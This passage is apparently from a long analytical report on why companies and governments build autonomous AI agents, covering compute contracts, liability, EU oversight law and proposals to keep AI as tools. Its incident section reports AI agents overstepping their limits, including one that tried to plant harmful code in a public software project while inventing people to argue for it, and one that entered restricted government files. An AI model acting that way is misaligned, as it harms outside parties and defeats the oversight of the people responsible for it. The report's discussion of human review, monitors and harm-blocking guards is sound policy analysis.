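L is research effort and C is computing for experiments, and both start at 1. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and output approaches ½^(1/ρ), or about 5. So an infinite number of automated researchers would get only about five times as much done unless they also had more computers. If σ is 1 or more, output has no such limit. The conclusion depends almost entirely on σ, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett admit.

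They also expected research jobs to be hard to automate. They judged that only six of a medical scientist's fourteen tasks needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involved handling samples, operating equipment or running long projects. They argued that by the time AI could do all of that, it would already have taken over many more routine jobs.

Critics answered that AI research is unusual. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive agent can be worth paying for. Failures matter less in research, because one good idea makes up for many bad ones. Few laws require a person to do the work, and the laboratories know this job better than any other and have years of records to train on. A government might also care more about research on chips and weapons than about the larger gains from automating shops and offices. Another objection was that coding agents had only just become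 good, so the fact that science had not sped up earlier proved little.

Events since then have partly supported each side. Software development, including the laboratories' own, has moved to agents well ahead of routine office work, so the critics were closer to right about which would come first. DeepMind's steady index fits the ceiling that Erdil and Barnett described, as does Anthropic's remark that research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments it can run. Erdil and Barnett's advice to the laboratories also holds up reasonably well. They predicted that agents for ordinary computer work would be more profitable than models built to help scientists, and Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from companies that want software written and documents handled.

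The disagreement may not matter much for the question of motive. Anthropic writes its code with the same agent it sells to customers, so it can pursue commercial and scientific aims with one product. Those aims would diverge only if a laboratory kept its best agents for itself because using them was worth more than selling them.

### Paying for computers before the customers arrive

Contracts for computing show most clearly how much is being bet on future agents. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, with payments spread over almost twenty years (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). The total is about 27 times the $33.24 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026, as quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

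| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic can probably pay for the first year of these contracts, since it had $131.65 billion in cash and annual run-rate revenue of $81 billion. The next three years are harder because the contracts would cost $117 billion a year, about 1.4 times its current annual revenue. To keep computing at 48% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need about $244 billion in revenue a year, three times its current rate.

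Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a laboratory has to order computing capacity years before it knows what customers will buy. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, a level of growth it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

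That is a forecast of demand, and the company calls it deliberately cautious. But demand for future models is still latent, so the forecast assumes that the models will keep improving and that sales will follow, as they have for three years. Curiosity has very little to do with it, since someone who only wanted to find out whether a general agent is possible would not need a lease that runs to 2045.

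Other companies carry part of the risk. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. The news site Forkast reports that separate companies set up by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have borrowed $71 billion to buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees part of their future value for about $30 billion of that debt. But EconoTimes notes that some of Anthropic's agreements may require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

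Some investors also sell to the companies they fund. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and 虎嗅网 lists agreements for Anthropic to buy about $114.5 billion of computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon. A cloud company can profit from such a deal even if its stake does badly, so its investment is weaker evidence that it believes in agents than an outside investor's would be.

### The cost of staying out

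Fear of losing to a competitor can justify a project that would otherwise be a bad investment. In the formula for expected profit, a company goes ahead if P × V − R is greater than zero, because staying out costs nothing. Suppose instead that staying out would lose it D dollars of its present business. It should then go ahead whenever

P × V − R > −D

The hypothetical project with a 1% chance of success and an expected loss of $40 million now makes sense for any company that would lose more than $40 million by leaving the field to others. In 2023, Google had a search business worth far more than that to protect. Each company's investment also raises D for the others, so several can spend more than they would like even if none of them makes a mistake.

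The laboratories describe their position in nearly these terms. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In June Anthropic supported a pause, but only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Such statements are convenient for a company that wants to carry on, but a sincere person in a race would say the same, so they don't show whether Anthropic is sincere.

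OpenAI and Anthropic were also racing to list their shares that year. The company that listed first could reach investors before they committed their money elsewhere, and neither had an incentive to describe agents to them as a side project.

### What governments want

China has set the most explicit targets for the spread of agents. In August 2025 its State Council, the national cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan, which calls for smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 in six key areas, including industry, consumption and government services. Because the targets combine agents with devices, phones with an AI assistant might count towards them. Even so, Chinese managers may now have a reason to install agents whether or not they save money.

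The United States government has mostly paid for autonomy in weapons. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline the military had reportedly received hundreds. The Pentagon still asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, about $9.4 billion of it for aircraft.

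Most of this military money buys narrow systems. A drone that can find its target after losing its radio link is highly autonomous, but it can't do anything else, and a commander would rather have a thousand of them than one machine that can also do other work. As in the desert races, military demand encourages autonomy but doesn't require generality.

Governments have begun to buy general agents too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agents for its own work. These contracts are small next to commercial sales. Even the full $200 million is little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so government demand can't explain the laboratories' budgets.

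In one case the government wanted more autonomy than the seller did. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a September analysis for investors, listed the resulting federal court fight among the matters the company's prospectus had to address.

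Governments probably influence the development of agents more through what they allow and encourage than through what they buy. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and officials who see AI as a contest with China have a reason to speed up permits for data centres and power stations. A government that wanted general agents badly enough could also keep funding them after customers lost interest, as Britain and France did with Concorde, though agents would cost much more.

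### Agents that nobody asked for

All the motives so far assume that somebody sets out to build an agent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith allowed for the possibility that nobody does. He estimated an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out, if such systems become possible by 2070. His first reason was that such systems are useful, but his other two do not depend on anybody wanting autonomy.

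The available training methods may lead companies to build agents. Suppose a company wants only a good forecast of electricity prices. If the cheapest way to get one is to train a general system that can look things up, run calculations and check its results, and then use it for the forecast, the company ends up with an agent. The low cost of adapting a foundation model already pushes companies in this direction.

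His other reason is that a system trained to solve hard enough problems may learn to plan, whether or not its makers were trying to teach it to. It may set itself intermediate goals because doing so helps it solve the problems.

AutoGPT is fair evidence that the ability to act came partly as a by-product of training models for other purposes. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text and to answer people helpfully, and a hobbyist turned it into an agent of sorts with a short program. But it was a bad agent. Agents reliable enough for people to pay for arrived after the laboratories had spent heavily on training models to use software and finish long tasks, which they did with customers in mind.

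This weakens the argument that agents need a large market before anyone will build them. Once a company has trained a capable model for any reason, even to answer questions, making it act costs little compared with training it. In the formula, R falls to almost nothing, so a few interested customers or one person working over a weekend can be enough to get an agent built.

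## Could risk, law or public choice keep AI systems as tools?

Turning a capable model into an agent costs little once the model is trained, so there will be people to build agents. AI systems could still remain tools if buyers refuse to let them act alone or governments forbid it. Most of what held buyers back in 2026 looks temporary, but it may last in some kinds of work.

### Agents that misbehaved

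In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 10 such runs out of 122. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but a project maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and customers cannot buy the models in that form.

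The other incident occurred in June, when one of OpenAI's agents got into public and restricted files connected with an Australian government website for health statistics. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September and said the agent had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the incident.

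Neither agent was working for a customer, so buyers could reasonably treat both incidents as the developers' problem. The incidents don't appear to have hurt sales. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue each grew by almost half in the third quarter, though the Australian news came out only at the end of it, and large companies take months to change their plans. Incidents like these have probably delayed some purchases while security staff checked what an agent could reach. An agent that ruined a paying customer would test demand much more severely.

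### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

When an employee orders the wrong goods, the employer usually has to pay for them. The law is less clear about software. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), a guide from the law firm Venable, notes that lawyers use "agent" to refer to a relationship of trust between two parties. An AI agent can't be one of those parties because no jurisdiction treats it as a legal person, according to an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society. So a person or a company has to answer for what an AI agent does.

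Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it doesn't know how courts will treat the actions of autonomous agents. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, a court might treat those actions as a product, a service or something else, and might or might not hold an organisation to a deal its agent made. Anthropic's contracts cap its liability to customers, but it warned that the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an agent causes the damage. The sums could be large because the agents keep deep access to customers' systems and can run for days, as Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) notes.

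Companies have a reason to list every risk they can think of, since a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case in court. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic's disclosure to investors devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, and SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250. The length of Anthropic's risk section shows that its lawyers were careful, but a buyer can learn very little from it about how often agents go wrong.

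In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that responsibility would fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent, though he wondered whether an innocent user should pay for a result nobody foresaw. Lawyers interviewed for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* thought that long-standing legal principles would guide the courts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects disputes to depend on whether an organisation can show who authorised an agent and what it did, so buyers can start keeping those records now.

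Unsettled liability therefore mostly delays demand. Once courts have ruled on a few expensive cases, buyers and sellers can price the risk. Companies also don't escape liability by avoiding agents. The Air Canada case involved a tool as defined here, since the passenger read the advice and made the decision.

Lack of insurance is a more serious limit. In an invented example, a firm with $5 million in assets gives an agent 100,000 jobs a year and saves $10 on each, or $1 million in all. One job in ten million causes a $20 million loss. The average loss is $200,000 a year, well below the savings, but each year the firm runs a 1% risk of a loss of four times its assets. If an insurer takes on that risk for $300,000 a year, the firm is still $700,000 better off. If nobody will insure it, a cautious owner may well keep a person in charge of each job.

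Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the money or the expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurers had the same difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s, and the US Congress solved it in 1957 by capping what operators would owe after an accident. A government that wanted agents could cap liability again. Without a cap, a lack of insurance lowers demand for autonomy wherever one mistake could be ruinous, especially among the smallest buyers.

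### Websites that turn agents away

An agent that shops or books travel has to use other companies' websites, and some of those companies object. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon said the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should be allowed to do whatever the customer may do.

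Amazon doesn't object to shopping agents in general, since it has one that buys things for its customers from other shops' websites. But it earns more than $50 billion a year from advertising, much of it from sellers who want shoppers to notice their products, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle is no use to those sellers.

Blocking makes consumer agents less valuable, because an agent that can't use the largest online shop saves its owner less time. I expect most shops to let agents in eventually, since small sellers gain customers by doing so. Etsy's sellers were the first to join when OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025. Amazon is large enough to hold out for longer. Blocking hardly affects coding agents, because they work mainly on their owners' systems.

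### The duty to keep a person watching

European law comes closest to requiring a person in charge of AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who can borrow. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand the results, ignore or reverse them, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. When a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

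Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Even when they apply, the duties will allow a lot of autonomy. An agent could process a thousand job applications without anyone approving each step, provided a trained person was watching and could overrule it. Most coding and office agents fall outside the high-risk list. The Act therefore rules out full autonomy in some fields and has little effect on demand elsewhere.

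The EU's older data protection rules may matter more. Since 2018 they have given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The ruling makes sense if people who approve everything add little safety, as Anthropic's tests with programmers suggested.

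### Will firms want to keep control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think firms would keep people in control even without such laws, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using commercially. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, including telling it what to do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to minding machines.

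Driverless cars fit that argument quite well. Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner later closed the service. Waymo, which had been more careful, kept growing.

Amazon also seems to require a human check on its own software only where a mistake would reach customers. After a brief interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though it blamed badly set access permissions and denied that AI was the cause. When newspapers reported that its junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, the company told Fortune (2026) that this was untrue.

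The usual reply is that competition will remove the human step anyway. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't, forcing the rest to copy them or close. If two firms sell the same service and one pays people to check every job, the other can charge less.

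A firm gains from dropping its reviewers only when they cost more than the mistakes they prevent, as in the break-even formula. Where mistakes are expensive, the firm that drops its reviewers will lose money, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their argument is weakest when somebody else bears the loss. A firm whose agent spams a million strangers saves the reviewers' wages and doesn't pay for the nuisance, so it can undercut a more careful rival unless someone makes it pay.

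Narayanan and Kapoor propose to control such races through regulation, which has worked in other industries. American and European rules require two pilots on large airliners, although the autopilot does most of the flying. An airline that used one pilot could sell cheaper tickets, but the rules forbid it, so its competitors are not forced to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, where no regulator has authority over the competitors.

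The controls they discuss are also compatible with many agents. Besides human approval, they include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting a system's access to what its task requires. Under most of these methods nobody approves each step, so the system is an agent by the definition used here. If they are right, demand will go well beyond tools but stop short of full autonomy.

### Is the outcome already fixed?

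The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think it is pointless to argue about whether to build tools or agents. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and argue that barriers can only delay it.

The founders' evidence is that inventions tend to arrive as soon as earlier inventions make them possible. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of producing aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both developed jet engines in the 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed nearly identical telephone designs at the patent office on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, money, street grids and a hereditary nobility after more than 10,000 years apart. The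 founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

They then argue that agents in particular are bound to come, because tools can't match them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand cleaning robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Any country that did without such machines would fall far behind the rest.

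The parallel inventions are good evidence that no single inventor matters much. This counts against the idea that agents depend on a few curious people, because if one team had lost interest, another would probably have built them. Google and Anthropic, for example, had models about as capable as GPT-4 within a year or so of its release. But the list of parallel inventions includes only things that somebody invented, and nobody keeps a record of the machines that were possible in 1886 but never built. Two people inventing the telephone on the same day is also no evidence of how many decisions a hospital will hand to software.

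Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, criticized the essay on similar grounds in *Technocalvinism*. Drago noted that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no draft animals, but they could have used handcarts. The Romans made an excellent concrete that later builders took nearly two thousand years to understand. Drago also accused the founders of changing their claim halfway through, from all technologies to those that give a decisive advantage. If they can say that any technology people decline was not decisive, no example could prove them wrong.

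Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades while both cost more than coal, and the subsidies helped make them cheap enough to compete. Drago thinks AI that assists people could follow the same path. Far more individuals want help with their work than companies want to replace their staff, so makers of assistive AI would have more customers to learn from and could improve their products faster. Drago adds that AI itself got started partly through choices that made little commercial sense, such as the donations that launched OpenAI.

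The comparison with solar power has a weakness. Customers can't tell whether their electricity came from a solar panel or a coal plant, but a tool leaves them with work that an agent would do. Drago also wrote that assistive AI was more useful than agents at the time, and called 2025 at best a year of "stumbling agents." But by September 2026 businesses were spending more on coding products than on chatbots, if Menlo Ventures' estimate is right. Drago's company wants to build each person an agent that would act and trade on their behalf. So Drago is arguing about who should own the agents and whether people keep their jobs, and the two sides disagree much less about autonomy than their titles suggest.

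Both sides also have a commercial interest in their position. The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job, and Drago's ends with a call for investors to fund alternatives like the one Drago is building.

### Technologies that people turned down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the research group that expected agents to be commercially desirable, lists valuable technologies that people did without. They include nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and several kinds of medical research. For example, American regulators effectively blocked human trials of a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s.

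The founders of Mechanize accept two of these cases, nuclear power and cloning, but argue that they are poor guides to AI. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, and that one generation of restraint on cloning proves little because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are the right comparison, since nothing else can do what they do and several countries built them despite strong efforts to prevent it.

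| Technology | What happened | Was there a substitute? | How soon would a user gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Construction nearly stopped | Yes, coal and gas | Years |
| Human cloning | Nobody is known to have done it | No | Decades |
| Strep A vaccine | Regulators blocked trials for about thirty years | Partly, antibiotics | Years |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU | Farmers grow almost none | Yes, ordinary seed and imports | One harvest |
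| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | For some, a powerful ally | At once |
| Strong encryption | US export limits collapsed in the 1990s | No | At once |

Nuclear weapons support Mechanize's case less than its founders suppose. Many countries that could have built them, including Germany and Japan, did not. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa took apart the six bombs it had made. Treaties and protection by allies helped. It also helped that bomb-making needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find.

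Genetically modified crops are a closer parallel to AI agents. European voters and governments rejected growing them, even though the seeds were on sale and farmers elsewhere had gained quickly. But the European Union still imports millions of tonnes of modified soya to feed its animals. A country that banned AI agents might likewise end up buying software and services that agents produced in countries without a ban.

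Training a leading model is more like building a bomb, because only a few companies can afford it and the data centres are hard to hide. Running a released model is more like using encryption, because anyone can copy the model. Public refusal could therefore slow the arrival of more capable agents if the main governments agreed to it, but removing agents as good as today's open models would be much harder. Agents are also harder to give up than anything on Grace's list, because no case in the table involved a product that thousands of companies already used every day.

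### Proposals to stay with tools

Several scientists want governments to make that choice. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should require AI companies to show that they can control a system before they sell it, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe. He calls any system that passes "tool AI". The term covers more than it does in this report, since it could include a driverless car if its makers could give good enough guarantees. Tegmark expects the United States and China each to restrict its own companies, because neither government wants to lose control to a machine, and then to press other countries to do the same.

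Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, is more specific about what to forbid. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of the three would face lighter rules. For systems with all three, he proposes making developers and their executives strictly liable for harm, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence. He also wants the law to limit computing to 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations a second to run one.

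A fixed limit on computing gets weaker every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company could do with 10^27 operations what took 8 × 10^27 two years earlier. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to keep it equally strict, and each reduction would restrict more companies whose products were legal the year before.

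Liability holds up better against private incentives because it changes how much profit each company expects from autonomy. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its agents cause will leave out the riskier kinds of autonomy without being told which they are. Liability works badly when the damage is more than the company can pay for. Many countries also need to adopt it, or developers will move to those that haven't.

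Buyers would give up less under these plans than the word "tool" suggests. They could keep chatbots, medical image readers, protein models and probably driverless taxis. They would lose the more capable general agents, and today's coding agents, the products on which businesses spend most, already come partway to the combination that Aguirre wants to stop. RAND estimated that, for a whole economy, safety would have to be worth between about one and three years of output to justify the sacrifice. The public may be more willing than buyers to accept that sacrifice. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. But the institute campaigns for that position, and people can oppose superhuman AI and still want agents for routine work such as filing expenses.

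Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes a different kind of AI rather than a ban. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would be very knowledgeable but have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain the data it receives, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

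A Scientist AI could also act as a guard for ordinary agents. Before an agent did anything, the guard would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if

P(harm | action, data) > threshold

The threshold for the probability of harm from each action would have to be extremely low for agents that work for a long time. Suppose it were one in 10,000, and an agent took 1,000 independent actions a day, each just under the threshold. The agent would have nearly a 10% chance of doing harm every day. A threshold of one in ten million would reduce the daily risk to about one in 10,000, but the guard would need to tell apart probabilities that small, and no one knows how to check that it could.

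The proposal faces two commercial problems. If Branwen is right that systems learn more by acting, a Scientist AI will tend to fall behind agents trained on the results of their own actions. The design also does not stop a customer from asking it for the best next step and connecting the answer to a program that carries it out, which is Wei Dai's method for making an agent. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with about $30 million, while Anthropic raised more than 2,000 times as much in a single funding round in May 2026.

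It has better prospects as a guard, because buyers could keep their agents. They would have to pay for a second system and accept that it would block some of the agent's actions. Claude Code's users already accept a much simpler automatic check that works in roughly this way.
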